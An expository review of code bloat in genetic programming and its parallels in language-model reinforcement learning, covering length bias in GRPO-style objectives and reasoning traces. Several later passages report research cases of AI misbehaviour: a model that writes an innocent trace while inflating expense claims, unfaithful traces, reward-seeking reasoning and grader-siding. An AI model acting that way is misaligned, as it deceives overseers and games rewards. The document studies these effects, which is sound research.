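William Langdon and Riccardo Poli proposed an explanation for this growth that does not require inert code to have a function. Programs that produce a given behaviour have a minimum length but no maximum, and their number rises steeply with length. Once improvements become hard to find, selection mostly keeps programs that are as good as their parents. Most such programs are long, so the search drifts towards greater length.

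The number of programs that do the same thing rises steeply with length. For example, x can be computed using only additions, one x and some number of zeros. With no zeros there is one such program, x itself. One zero gives two, x + 0 and 0 + x. Two zeros give 6, three give 20, and ten give 184,756. The extra length is inert, but it doesn't protect anything. It is there because most of the ways to write the program include it.

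This theory is the most general of the group. It should apply to any search that scores programs of varying length by a fixed test, whether the search uses crossover or mutation. It also predicts that growth will stop if selection no longer penalizes programs for being worse than their parents. Experiments with random selection have confirmed this prediction, including some that used only mutation. But the other theories make the same prediction, so these experiments do not favor this theory over the others.

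### Deep changes do less harm

*Modification Point Depth and Genome Growth in Genetic Programming* (Luke, 2003) presents Luke's own theory, which concerns where in the tree a change occurs. He observed, as others had before him, that changes far from the root tend to affect fitness less than changes near it. Langdon's logic programs show one reason. Over his 64 test cases, each input carries 64 bits of information, but the AND of two different inputs carries only 51.9. Every function on the way to the root can lose some information, so a difference deep in the tree may disappear before it reaches the output.

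Large trees have more deep nodes. If every function takes two inputs, a full tree of 31 nodes has none more than four steps from the root, while a full tree of 127 nodes has 96, about three quarters of the total. A random cut is therefore more likely to cause only a mild change in the larger tree, and when mild changes are the safest, large trees leave more surviving children. Deep cuts also remove small branches, which produces the same asymmetry as removal bias even if no part of the tree is inert.

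The correlation between depth and harm shows that the conditions for this kind of growth exist, but not how much of the growth in an ordinary run is of this kind.

### Crossover produces many tiny programs

The most recent of the main theories comes from Stephen Dignum, Poli and others. It starts from the fact that when two trees swap branches, their average size does not change, because one gains exactly what the other loses. If two 15-node parents swap a 7-node branch for a single leaf, the children have 9 and 21 nodes, which still average 15.

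Repeated crossover does change the spread of sizes, pushing the population towards a lopsided distribution with many very small programs and a few very large ones. For example, four programs with 1, 1, 9 and 49 nodes have an average size of 15. Single-node programs can hardly solve anything, so selection discards them, and the remaining two average 29. Crossover then produces more tiny programs, selection discards those, and the average rises again.

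This theory makes unusually specific predictions, and several have held up. Populations bloated more readily when their initial programs already followed the lopsided size distribution. Limits on program size sped up growth early in a run because they increased the number of small programs. Silva considers the theoretical and experimental support strong, but the theory applies only to systems that use subtree crossover.

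### Growth depends on selection

Lee Altenberg had suggested that programs might grow even if selection ignored fitness. A program cannot shrink below one node, but its growth has no limit, so random changes near the minimum size would tend to make programs larger. Tackett's experiments contradicted this. He found that growth was proportional to the strength of selection and stopped only when selection ignored fitness. His explanation was hitchhiking, in which inert code spreads because it sits next to useful code. Other researchers later also found no bloat under random selection.

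All the theories above involve selection, but they differ in whether they require inert code and in what kind of change they require.

| Theory | Does it need inert code? | What kind of change does it need? |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from crossover | Yes | Any change that often does damage |
| Removal bias | Yes | Replacing one branch with another |
| More long programs | No, though much of the added length is inert | Any change that can alter length |
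| Modification-point depth | No | Changes at different depths in a tree |
| Crossover bias | No | Subtree crossover |

As Silva points out, the one thing that would reliably end bloat is therefore the one thing that a search cannot give up.

### After fitness reaches its maximum

Langdon used long runs on the 6-multiplexer to test whether selection still has an effect once every program in a population is perfect. In one typical run, all 500 programs had reached the maximum score by generation 312. After that, average size sometimes fell for many generations in a row, which it had not done early in the run, but over thousands of generations the programs continued to grow.

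Crossover still occasionally damaged a child program. After generation 312, a third of the generations contained only perfect programs, 28% contained one imperfect program and 18% contained two. Each generation used 1,000 tournaments of seven programs to choose the parents, so a single imperfect program appeared in about 14 of them and lost. Imperfect programs never had children and tended to be smaller than average, so removing them raised the average size. Bloat could therefore continue without further improvement in fitness, as long as selection kept removing damaged children.

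In the same run, 51% of the 6,695 damaged children were smaller than the parent that supplied their root, and 30% were larger. Harmful crossovers therefore tended to remove more than they added, as removal bias implies. But this effect was small compared with the effect of parent size. In 90% of cases, the parent that supplied the root was itself smaller than the population average. Small trees were more likely to produce damaged children, as the protection theory predicts.

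The large trees were protected mostly by subtrees whose output happened to be the same on all 64 test cases. Langdon calls these subtrees constants, and most were not introns in his strict sense. Crossover could alter a constant by changing the code beneath it, but it seldom did. Over the 500 generations after generation 312, 99.6% of children differed from their parents only in code beneath a constant. Of these nearly 500 children per generation, an average of about 1.9 were damaged. Of the two or so children per generation that crossover altered elsewhere, an average of 0.8 were damaged. A change elsewhere was thus about a hundred times as likely to do harm. One program from generation 400 had 15,495 instructions, of which 111 were effective.

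Langdon argues that this protection should eventually limit bloat. If a tree has N nodes, of which C form an effective core, a random cut hits the core with probability C/N. In a population of P programs, the expected number of hits per generation is P × C/N, which falls to one when N = P × C. In much larger trees, crossover rarely damages anything, so selection has almost nothing to remove and tree size changes at random. With 500 programs and an average core of 497 instructions, the limit would be about 248,500 nodes.

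To look for such a limit, he ran ten populations of 50 programs for up to 100,000 generations with no cap on size. He expected growth to level off at around 25,000 nodes. The median average size was 42,507, which is reasonably close, but the largest trees in each run reached between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes before sizes fell again. By the end of each run, the average tree was at most 6% of the size of that run's largest. The formula therefore gives a rough typical size rather than a maximum. The test was also indirect, because only two of the ten runs solved the problem and the size of the core in these runs was unknown.

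### Systems that do not bloat

Ratle and Sebag built the grammar-based method described earlier partly to find out whether programs need introns. They reasoned that if introns are useful in themselves, a system without crossover, like theirs, should either produce them anyway or perform badly for lack of them. Their method did neither on the problem they tried.

*Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* helps to show why evolved programs grow. It describes a system that writes every program from scratch, choosing grammar rules according to their weights. After each generation, the system raises the weights of rules that appear in the two best programs and lowers those of rules in the two worst, by 0.1% per appearance. Average program size stayed almost constant over 20 runs. In ordinary genetic programming on the same problem, size fell over the first few generations,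 began to climb once large workable trees had appeared, and then rose exponentially until the end.

The comparison does not show which part of ordinary genetic programming causes bloat, because the new method dropped crossover, surviving programs and inherited code all at once. It also capped the depth of its program trees and changed its weights very slowly. In the ordinary runs, the best program ended up very small while most of the population was huge, so the average program can be a poor guide to the best one.

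Cartesian genetic programming avoids bloat in a different way, and it keeps its inert code. A program is a numbered list of nodes, each of which takes its inputs from earlier nodes or from the problem's inputs. The output comes from a chosen node, and any node with no path to it is inert. The list usually has a fixed length, so bloat here means growth in the connected part. Miller (2001), in *What Bloat?*, tested two versions on Boolean logic problems, one that allowed redundant nodes and one that did not. He found very weak bloat or none, depending on the version.

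Miller attributed the lack of bloat in Cartesian programs to neutral drift, the build-up of changes that don't affect fitness. Other researchers suggested that the method favours short programs. Later experiments ruled out both explanations, so the cause remains unknown. Even so, Cartesian programs show that inert code can be plentiful without runaway growth.

### Do introns help the search?

Peter Angeline, who named introns in 1994, warned against removing them. He noted that artificial introns had helped some related algorithms, and argued that an effect that arises by itself in evolution may be important to evolution's success. Some evidence supports him. When crossover is very destructive, populations with introns can end up with shorter effective code, perhaps because crossover is less likely to hit it. Researchers have also reported that deleting inert code during a run can hurt performance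 or make the population settle too early on a mediocre solution.

Introns waste computation. The protection they give can also slow evolution, because a crossover that can't harm a program usually can't improve it either. In Langdon's run, almost every child differed from its parent only in sheltered code. This did no damage there because the programs were already perfect, but a population that had not yet solved its problem would have tried hardly any useful changes.

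Much of the disagreement may come from differences between systems. Silva reports that adding artificial introns has generally helped linear genetic programming but usually made tree-based genetic programming worse. In Cartesian programs, inert nodes can supply untested variations besides absorbing damage. Mutation can alter a disconnected node repeatedly without affecting fitness, and a later mutation may connect the node and bring all those changes into use at once. *Neutral genetic drift* (Turner and Miller, 2015) describes such drift as a strong aid in escaping local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves. The supply of inert code does not have to keep growing to be useful in this way.

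### Programs evolved by language models

Some newer systems use a language model in place of random crossover and mutation. The system shows the model an existing program, often with its score and other feedback, and asks for an improved version. An evaluator runs the new version, and the better programs go into later prompts. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected 121 such runs, each with 100 rounds of changes, from four systems and five models.

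Growth was modest. On mathematical problems, the best program at the end of a run had a median of 1.33 times as many lines as the starting program. The count of hard-coded numbers grew more, to 1.70 times the original. On competitive programming problems, where runs started from large programs, both ratios stayed at about 1.0.

These figures don't show that language models have solved bloat. The longer programs also scored better, and the study did not measure how much of their code was inert. It tracked the size of the best program, but in Ratle and Sebag's ordinary runs the best program was small while the rest of the population was bloating. The study's runs were also short, with a median of six steps from the starting program to the final best one on mathematics and four on competitive programming. Trees usually bloat over far more generations than that.

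Pelleriti and colleagues did find much wasted effort. In the median run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. These lines typically returned within five rounds, and the share of restored lines rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. A restored line is not necessarily inert, since deleting it may have been the mistake, but the search was still repeating earlier work.

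A simpler method could also have achieved most of what many of the later edits did. The most common kind of edit adjusted numerical settings, although edits that changed the algorithm were more likely to raise the score. The researchers took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned only their numerical settings, with 24 trials each. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the full run.

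In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) tested how a language model changes programs without selection. They asked a model to alter a small robot-control program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result. They then counted the different program skeletons in each chain of alterations. A skeleton keeps a program's structure but ignores details such as whether the robot turns left or right. In 87% of 150 chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different skeletons, compared with about 143 for random subtree mutation. Many chains ended up alternating between a few versions of the same program.

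The number of skeletons in a chain depended heavily on the prompt's wording and the model. When one prompt asked for "a small mutation", the average chain contained only 1.7 skeletons. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225, more than random mutation did. Most of the chains came from a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and in the study smaller models and those without reasoning repeated themselves more.

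Gurkan and colleagues did not measure growth, and they limited the depth of the randomly mutated trees so that growth would not distort the comparison. But a skeleton largely fixes a program's size, so a chain that stays within one or two skeletons cannot have grown much. Without selection, this lack of growth is expected. The new finding is that the source of variation is itself strongly biased toward certain programs. The argument from the greater number of long programs assumes that a search moves fairly freely among programs of equal fitness, and many of these models did not. If such a system does bloat under selection, part of the reason may be the kind of program the model tends to write.

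## Traits that spread because they accompany success

In Walter Tackett's explanation of bloat, inert code can spread without having any function. Suppose a program contains the useful branch x·x with a useless (y − y) added to it. The program scores well, so selection copies it, and crossover carries the branch into other programs, often with the (y − y) still attached. Tackett called this hitchhiking, the word biologists use when a neutral gene spreads because it sits near a beneficial one on a chromosome.

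A program with the cluttered branch beats programs that lack x·x, but it has no advantage over one with a plain x·x. Hitchhiking can therefore explain why useless code becomes common while a population is improving, but not why cluttered versions keep displacing clean ones. That requires another theory, such as protection from crossover.

Something similar can happen to reasoning traces, because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Suppose a model writes eight responses to a question and four are correct. The correct ones have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. If the phrase "this is a nice problem" appears in three correct responses and one incorrect one, its advantages add up to +2. The update will tend to make the phrase more likely, even if it had no effect on any answer. But if the phrase is unrelated to success, it will appear in more incorrect responses than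 correct ones just as often, and the effects will largely cancel over many questions. The phrase will keep becoming more likely only if it accompanies success more often than it would by chance, perhaps because the model tends to write it when using a good method.

### How selection changes an average

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, puts a number on this. Take a population of N programs, each with a size and a fitness, where higher fitness is better. Under fitness-proportional selection, a program's chance of becoming a parent is its share of the total fitness. The effect on average size follows in three steps:

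1. The chance of picking a given program is its fitness ÷ (N × mean fitness).
2. Weighting each size by that chance gives the expected size of a parent: mean(size × fitness) ÷ mean fitness.
3. Subtracting the population's mean size gives the expected change: [mean(size × fitness) − mean size × mean fitness] ÷ mean fitness.

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of size and fitness, which is positive when larger programs tend to be fitter. So the expected change is Cov(size, fitness) ÷ mean fitness. Symmetric crossover, which treats both parents alike, leaves the average size unchanged, so the formula also gives the expected change from one generation to the next.

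Here is an example with four programs:

| Size | Fitness | Chance of being picked | Size × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 4/24 | 1.67 |
| 20 | 6 | 6/24 | 5.00 |
| 30 | 8 | 8/24 | 10.00 |
| 40 | 6 | 6/24 | 10.00 |

The mean size is 25, the mean fitness is 6, and the mean of size × fitness is 160. The covariance is 160 − 25 × 6 = 10, so the expected growth is 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.67 nodes. The last column adds up to 26.67, which is also 1.67 above the mean size of 25. The largest program is not the fittest, but the average size still rises because the smallest program is the least fit.

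William Langdon and Riccardo Poli used the equation in the late 1990s to argue that selection for fitness is enough to cause bloat. Poli and Nicholas McPhee later derived the size formula from a theory of subtree crossover and used it to calculate a penalty on size.

For other kinds of selection, the expected number of times a program is picked takes the place of fitness. The selection method can make a large difference when almost every program is perfect, as in Langdon's long runs. Suppose 499 perfect programs have 1,000 nodes each, and one program with 500 nodes fails a single test case out of 64. Fitness-proportional selection would pick the failing program almost as often as each of the others, and mean size would rise by about 0.016 nodes. Tournaments of seven would almost always reject it, and mean size would rise by about one node.

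Most theories of bloat are competing explanations for the positive covariance between a program's size and the number of times it is picked. Damaged children may be smaller than average, or crossover may produce tiny programs that cannot solve anything. The Price equation holds in either case, so a run that obeys it isn't evidence for one theory over another. The equation does explain why growth stops under random selection, where the expected covariance is zero.

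### The same equation for a policy

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the Price equation for language models. It is one of the few works to link genetic algorithms and language models directly, because it cites Lee Altenberg's 1995 use of the equation for genetic algorithms. It does not discuss bloat.

Their population consists of every possible pair of a question and a response, each counted according to its probability. A trait is any property that one can score for such a pair, and its level is the average score. The weight ω of a pair is its probability after an update divided by its probability before. The change in the trait's level is then:

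change in level = Cov(ω, score) + mean(ω × change in score)

The first term, called selection, covers changes in which responses the model writes. Suppose half of a model's responses contain a certain phrase. If an update makes each of those responses 2% more likely and each of the others 2% less likely, the covariance is 0.01, and the phrase's frequency rises from 50% to 51%.

The second term, called transmission, covers changes in a response's score when its text stays the same. It is zero for length, because a response of 300 tokens has 300 tokens whichever version of the model wrote it. It can be nonzero for inert steps, because a written step becomes inert if the model learns to do that calculation internally. The equation could therefore separate two reasons for a rise in inert steps. The model may be writing more text of a kind that was already useless, or it may no longer need text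 that it was already writing.

The equation is an identity: it follows from the definitions and holds for any update, even a random one. It does not predict how large the covariance will be. In genetic programming, a researcher can calculate the covariance before breeding begins, because the selection rule converts fitness into an expected number of offspring. A neural network has no such rule. All its responses depend on the same parameters, so rewarding one response changes the probabilities of others. Soubki and colleagues had to measure ω by scoring the same responses with the models from before and after the update. They describe the result as a way to account for changes rather than forecast them.

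Their definition of hitchhiking is also broader than Tackett's, covering any trait that training makes more or less common but that the reward does not explicitly target. With an outcome reward, this includes careful arithmetic, which produces right answers but is never scored itself. The covariance alone does not distinguish such a trait from a useless one.

The paper opens with the long tail of the male widowbird, which it presents as a trait that accompanies reproductive success without causing it. But in the 1982 experiment that the paper cites, males mated more after a researcher lengthened their tails, which suggests that the tail was a cause of success. Finding out whether a trait of reasoning traces causes success or only accompanies it takes a similar experiment, in which researchers add or remove the trait and measure how often the model is right.

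### Three tests of the equation

In their simplest test, Soubki and colleagues used a policy small enough to calculate exactly. It had 512 questions with 16 possible responses each, all equally likely at the start. Each response had a hidden quality, which alone determined its chance of a reward. Some responses also had a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. The rewards were the same in every version, so the correlation alone accounts for the difference, which makes this an example of hitchhiking in Tackett's sense.

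The second test trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. A typical question asked for (36 + 22) × 6 and gave four options. The prompt also included a hint, such as "Another person suggested D." Only a correct answer earned a reward, whether or not it matched the hint. The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and other runs had no hints. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses to each question.

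To measure how far the model followed hints, the researchers paired each of 512 fixed questions with two different wrong hints. The score is how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested the other wrong option. A score of 0 means the hint has no effect, and 1 means the model always copies it.

The score was near zero at the end of training when hints had been absent or had been right 10% or 25% of the time. When hints had been right half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in one run in three. At both 75% and 90%, it did so in two runs in three. The equation's estimate of the average change was within 0.016 of the measured change in every condition.

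This is weak evidence about inert steps, because following hints itself increased reward. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so copying a hint that is right 90% of the time earns more reward than guessing. The model learned this shortcut in training and kept using it when the hints were wrong. The responses were also at most 56 tokens long, which left little room for useless reasoning. The differences between runs are more informative. Even with the same kind of questions and equally reliable hints, only some runs produced a model that copied hints, so the reward rule alone did not determine whether the habit spread.

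In the third test, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base for 20 updates on grade-school word problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, and tracked 15 of them. Before training, five of these features were more active in correct responses, five in incorrect ones, and five had almost no correlation with correctness. The researchers trained only the layers after the one they measured, so a given text always produced the same feature scores and the transmission term was zero.

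Features generally became more active if they were linked to correct answers and less active if they were linked to incorrect ones. Most of this change came within the first three to five updates, although accuracy continued to improve after that. The equation's estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes between updates. Since the equation is an identity, this agreement mainly confirms that the sampling was accurate. More interestingly, a feature's correlation with reward before training usually predicted whether it would become more or less active, though not by how much.

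The changes may be uneven in size partly because the researchers calculated these correlations across all the questions together. A feature that is active on easy questions will then correlate with success. GRPO, however, compares only responses to the same question, so it does not reinforce the feature for appearing on easy ones.

None of the three tests measured length or legibility. Some of the 15 features might track length, because each feature's score was its highest activation in the response, and a longer response has more chances to produce a high activation. Soubki and colleagues did not label the features, so this is a guess. Their method would be easy to apply to length by counting tokens. Measuring legibility would require a reader that stays the same throughout training, because otherwise the scores could change just because the reader had changed.

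### Reasoning that outlives its use

Some researchers use the term "vestigial reasoning" for useless text left over from training, by analogy with organs that have lost their function. Unlike a hitchhiking phrase, which may never have helped, vestigial text may have helped at first and then become unnecessary as the model learned to do the same work internally.

In one experiment, a model wrote a trace and then approved or refused a loan application, and training rewarded decisions that followed a rule the prompt did not state. Suppose the rule is to approve Canadians and refuse Americans. Early in training, the model might approve a Canadian for an unrelated reason, such as a steady job. Training rewards the decision and also reinforces the remarks in the trace about the job. Meanwhile, the model learns to respond to nationality, which it may do by writing "the applicant is Canadian" in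 its trace or internally when it gives its answer. Once it can do this internally, neither writing down the applicant's nationality nor dropping the remarks about the job increases the reward.

If this account is right, the trained model should be able to do the task without its trace. When a researcher made it answer immediately, it usually made the same decisions. Its accuracy fell slightly, perhaps because it had never been trained to answer that way. The finished model therefore seldom needed its trace for this task. Finding out whether the trace was useful earlier would require the same test on versions of the model saved during training.

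The account may also explain a puzzling result from the same setting. After training, the deciding attribute appeared in the model's traces more often under some rules and less often under others. If the rule is to approve applicants with a positive net income, the model's ordinary remarks about income lead to the right decision, so training reinforces them. If the rule is to approve applicants with a negative net income, the same remarks lead to the wrong decision. Training then reinforces traces that leave income out even though it determines the answer, so a trace could be legible but unfaithful.

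Sceptics doubt that training with a pure outcome reward leaves much text of this kind. Several of the best-known examples come from models in unfamiliar situations, or from training that also penalized the content of the trace. In one example of such training, a model filed expense claims and got more reward for larger payouts, but lost reward if it openly planned to lie. It learned to write an innocent trace and then inflate the claims, and it kept inflating them when a researcher deleted the trace. Because the penalty had shaped what the model wrote, the case is weak evidence about outcome rewards alone.

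The loan task is also easy enough for a model to do without writing anything. On hard mathematics problems, a model may never learn to do all the work internally, in which case the trace would remain useful.

A further objection is that useless text usually lowers a trace's expected reward. Even without a length penalty, a trace that runs past the model's maximum length earns no reward. This pressure is weak when most traces end well before the limit. It might make a model drop words such as "the" in very long traces but not give up useless lines of thought in short ones.

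### How far a passenger can travel

An invented example shows why hitchhiking tends to stop by itself. Suppose a model has a good method that is right 90% of the time and a poor one that is right 50% of the time, and it uses the good method in 20% of its responses. It writes a useless phrase in 50% of its good-method responses and 10% of the others, so the phrase appears in 18% of all responses. Responses with the phrase are right about 72% of the time and those without it about 55%, so the phrase covaries positively with success. If training leads the model to use the good method every time, the phrase's frequency rises to 50%. Responses with and without the phrase then succeed equally often, and selection no longer favors or disfavors it.

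The example assumes that training does not favour one wording over another within the same method. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses how such wordings compete during training with automatically checked rewards. It assigns each response an "evolution advantage" and compares it with a reference level for the response's strategy. Wordings above that level gain probability and those below lose it, so one wording of a method can displace the others.

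For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance with reward has a simple form:

Cov(trait, reward) = p × (1 − p) × (success rate with the trait − success rate without it)

Here p is the share of responses with the trait. A very rare or almost universal trait has a small covariance with success, however closely the two are associated. If the difference in success rates between responses with and without the trait is the same, a trait that starts in 10% of responses has about nine times the covariance of one that starts in 1%.

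Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines how a model's starting state affects what it learns, and describes the pattern as "rich-get-richer". If this pattern applies to reasoning traces, phrases common in human writing should have a large head start over shorthand or private codes that a pretrained model almost never produces.

*Physics of RL* extends this kind of model by letting success rates change during training, and studies when explicit reasoning about how to obtain reward becomes common. In its toy model, responses with and without such reasoning have separate success rates, which both improve with practice. If responses without the reasoning improve quickly, their success rate catches up before the reasoning has become common, and the reasoning stays rare. If they improve slowly, the reasoning becomes dominant. How quickly internal methods improve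 relative to written ones could likewise determine how much vestigial text remains in a trace.

In the toy model, adding more kinds of training task also helps reasoning about reward more than it helps task-specific skills, because reasoning about reward carries over much better from one kind of task to another. The rarer this general habit is at the start, the more variety it needs to outcompete those skills. This suggests that, in reasoning traces, an all-purpose habit such as "let me double-check" should spread more readily than a remark that only fits geometry problems. This is an inference, since the model ignores the drawbacks of length and treats each habit as a single number.

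Researchers have begun to measure these quantities in real training runs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more common. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models.

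Evidence from individual models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that a model increasingly sided with its grader during training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. One negative result does not refute the toy models, in which the outcome depends on the trait's starting frequency and the mix of tasks, but it does mean that a trait's spread in one model is a poor basis for assuming it will spread in another.

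## Why traces lengthen in training, and which theories of bloat apply

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer as its accuracy rose, which DeepSeek-AI interpreted as the model learning to think longer about hard problems. Other researchers later attributed part of the growth to GRPO, whose formula treats long and short responses differently. If they are right, some of the extra text is more like bloat than reasoning.

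### Dividing by response length

For a group of G responses to one question, GRPO adjusts the policy to maximize this objective, averaged over questions:

J = (1/G) × Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) × Σₜ min[ρᵢₜ × Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ] − β × KL

Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i, and Aᵢ is its advantage. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the probability of token t under the policy being trained, divided by its probability under the policy that generated the response. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio far from 1. The last term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model.

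At the start of an update every ratio is 1, so each token has a weight of Aᵢ ÷ |oᵢ|. Longer wrong answers therefore get a smaller penalty per token. With an advantage of −1, the penalty per token is 0.01 in a 100-token response and 0.001 in a 1,000-token one.

To see how this can lengthen traces, suppose a model has only two options at some point, "So" and "Wait", and is equally likely to write either. Both lead to wrong answers, "So" after 100 tokens and "Wait" after 1,000. GRPO pushes "So" down ten times as hard as "Wait". Because the two probabilities must add up to one, "Wait" becomes more likely even though it also led to a wrong answer. If both answers had been right, GRPO would have pushed "So" up harder, and the shorter response would have become more likely.

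### Removing the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified this bias and proposed a corrected objective, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"). It divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of by each response's length. It also stops dividing the advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, because that step gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

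They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with each objective, GRPO and Dr. GRPO, on competition mathematics questions, rewarding only the outcome. With both, responses at first grew longer as rewards rose. When rewards began to level off, GRPO's responses kept growing, while Dr. GRPO's did not grow in the same way. On five test sets, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same. Growth without a gain in accuracy fits the definition of bloat. But the two objectives differ in two ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the effect came from dividing by length.

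The same study gives another reason to doubt that length measures reasoning skill. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, wrote "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's responses contained self-reflection more often, but responses with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

If the bias works through wrong answers, a model trained only on right ones should not produce longer responses. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They compared GRPO with a correct-only version of training, which just raised the probability of correct responses, and a two-sided version, which also lowered the probability of wrong ones. Wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer with GRPO and the two-sided version, but lengths stayed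 about the same with the correct-only version. Wrong answers could also lengthen because the questions a model still gets wrong late in training tend to be hard. However, the correct-only run also had fewer wrong answers over time, and they did not get longer.

Models may also learn something useful from wrong answers. Qwen-2.5-1.5B solved 54% of the Countdown test puzzles after training on correct responses only, 66% with the two-sided version and 71% with GRPO. The order was reversed for a smaller model, so this evidence is mixed. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained two reasoning models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics, sometimes using only the wrong responses. Training on wrong responses alone nearly matched standard training, and gave better results when the researchers added distracting text to the prompt.

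### An argument from where a response stops

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, starting from PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older method on which GRPO builds. PPO trains a second network that, after each token, predicts the final reward. A token's advantage is the sum of the later changes in that prediction, each multiplied by λ, usually 0.95, once for every token of distance.

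Suppose the prediction barely moves until the end, when the actual reward differs from it by R. The last token then gets an advantage of R, the one before it 0.95R, the one before that 0.9025R, and so on. In a long response these add up to about R ÷ (1 − λ), or 20R, however many tokens there are. The training code then averages over all T tokens, which gives the main result of their first theorem:

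average loss ≈ −R ÷ (T × (1 − λ))

With R = −1, a wrong answer has a loss of 0.2 at 100 tokens and 0.02 at 1,000. Training reduces the loss, so it favours the longer wrong answer. With R = +1, a right answer has a loss of −0.2 at 100 tokens and −0.02 at 1,000, so training favours the shorter one. If λ is 1, every token gets the full R and length no longer has this effect, but errors in the predictions then add up over long responses and make training unstable.

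To isolate the effect, the researchers used PPO to train a small reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response earned the same negative reward. Its responses grew longer as the loss fell. The test is narrow, but it shows that traces can lengthen even when longer responses are no more successful.

Fatemi and colleagues disagree with Liu, Chen and colleagues about why GRPO has a similar tendency. They point out that a response with ten times as many tokens also has ten times as many terms in its sum, so dividing by length leaves its total loss unchanged. They instead attribute the tendency to the token that ends the response. When a response has a negative advantage, lowering the probability of stopping at that point reduces the loss, so the model becomes more likely to keep writing. When the advantage is positive, stopping there becomes more likely.

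The objection is correct about the total loss, but the original claim was that the weight on each token falls with length, and it still does. The argument about stopping is also incomplete, because a negative advantage lowers the probability of every token in the response, including each "Wait" that made it long. The argument is still useful, though, because it would still apply to Dr. GRPO.

The two accounts overlap more than the dispute suggests, because both depend on dividing by response length. *Concise Reasoning* also proves that GRPO usually reinforces the shorter of two similar correct responses more strongly, and the ratio of lengths in that theorem comes from this division. The PPO result likewise depends on averaging over the response's T tokens. PPO's published formula does not include that average, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found it in all five open-source implementations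 they examined.

Both accounts imply that training on problems a model sometimes solves should shorten its traces. Fatemi and colleagues trained on small sets of competition problems that the model initially solved between 16% and 37.5% of the time, and its responses shortened as accuracy rose. In another experiment, they used PPO on eight problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response on MATH-500 fell from 4,842 tokens to 1,965, and its accuracy fell from 84.2% to 81.0%. Both models in the experiment lost between one and about three percentage points on each of the three mathematics tests, although the paper calls accuracy stable.

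### Length bias in newer objectives

Later training methods weigh tokens in different ways. The table leaves out the ratios and the clipping.

| Objective | Weight of each token in a response with advantage A |
|---|---|
| GRPO | A ÷ the response's length |
| Dr. GRPO | A ÷ a constant, with A not scaled by the spread of rewards |
| DAPO | A ÷ the total number of tokens in the group |
| GSPO | A ÷ the response's length |
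| LUSPO | A |

GSPO (group sequence policy optimization) uses one probability ratio for a whole response instead of one for each token. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that GSPO shortened the responses of a model that reads images and text, while GRPO lengthened them under the same conditions.

They attribute the difference to the balance between right and wrong answers. In GRPO, the total advantages of the two groups are equal in size. If 4 of 16 responses are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so each group's total is 6.93 in size. The preference for short right answers therefore offsets much of the preference for long wrong ones. GSPO clips whole responses, and with the usual settings it clips more wrong ones than right ones. The right answers then dominate the update, and responses get shorter.

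LUSPO, the method the study proposes, multiplies each response's term by the response's length, so that every token counts equally. This is close to the correction in Dr. GRPO, but here it made responses longer. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct averaged 6,757 tokens per response with GSPO and 11,014 with LUSPO, and its accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems was 59.2% with GSPO and 76.3% with LUSPO. Correcting a length bias can lengthen or shorten traces, depending on which answers the uncorrected method favoured.

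Length bias also depends on which responses the model trains on. *R²PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) kept GRPO's division by length but added a small network that makes the training responses more varied and is removed after training. The paper reports less length bias than with ordinary GRPO and slightly higher average accuracy.

### When longer traces are better

A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculations it can do in sequence before producing the next token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can start the next calculation from there. A problem with many dependent steps may therefore need a long trace, and training on such problems should favour longer traces because the added steps help solve them.

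A result from Liu, Yin and colleagues on training data fits this argument. GSPO shortened responses when the model trained on one set of questions about images and diagrams. When they added mathematics questions that needed more complex reasoning, responses grew longer under the same objective.

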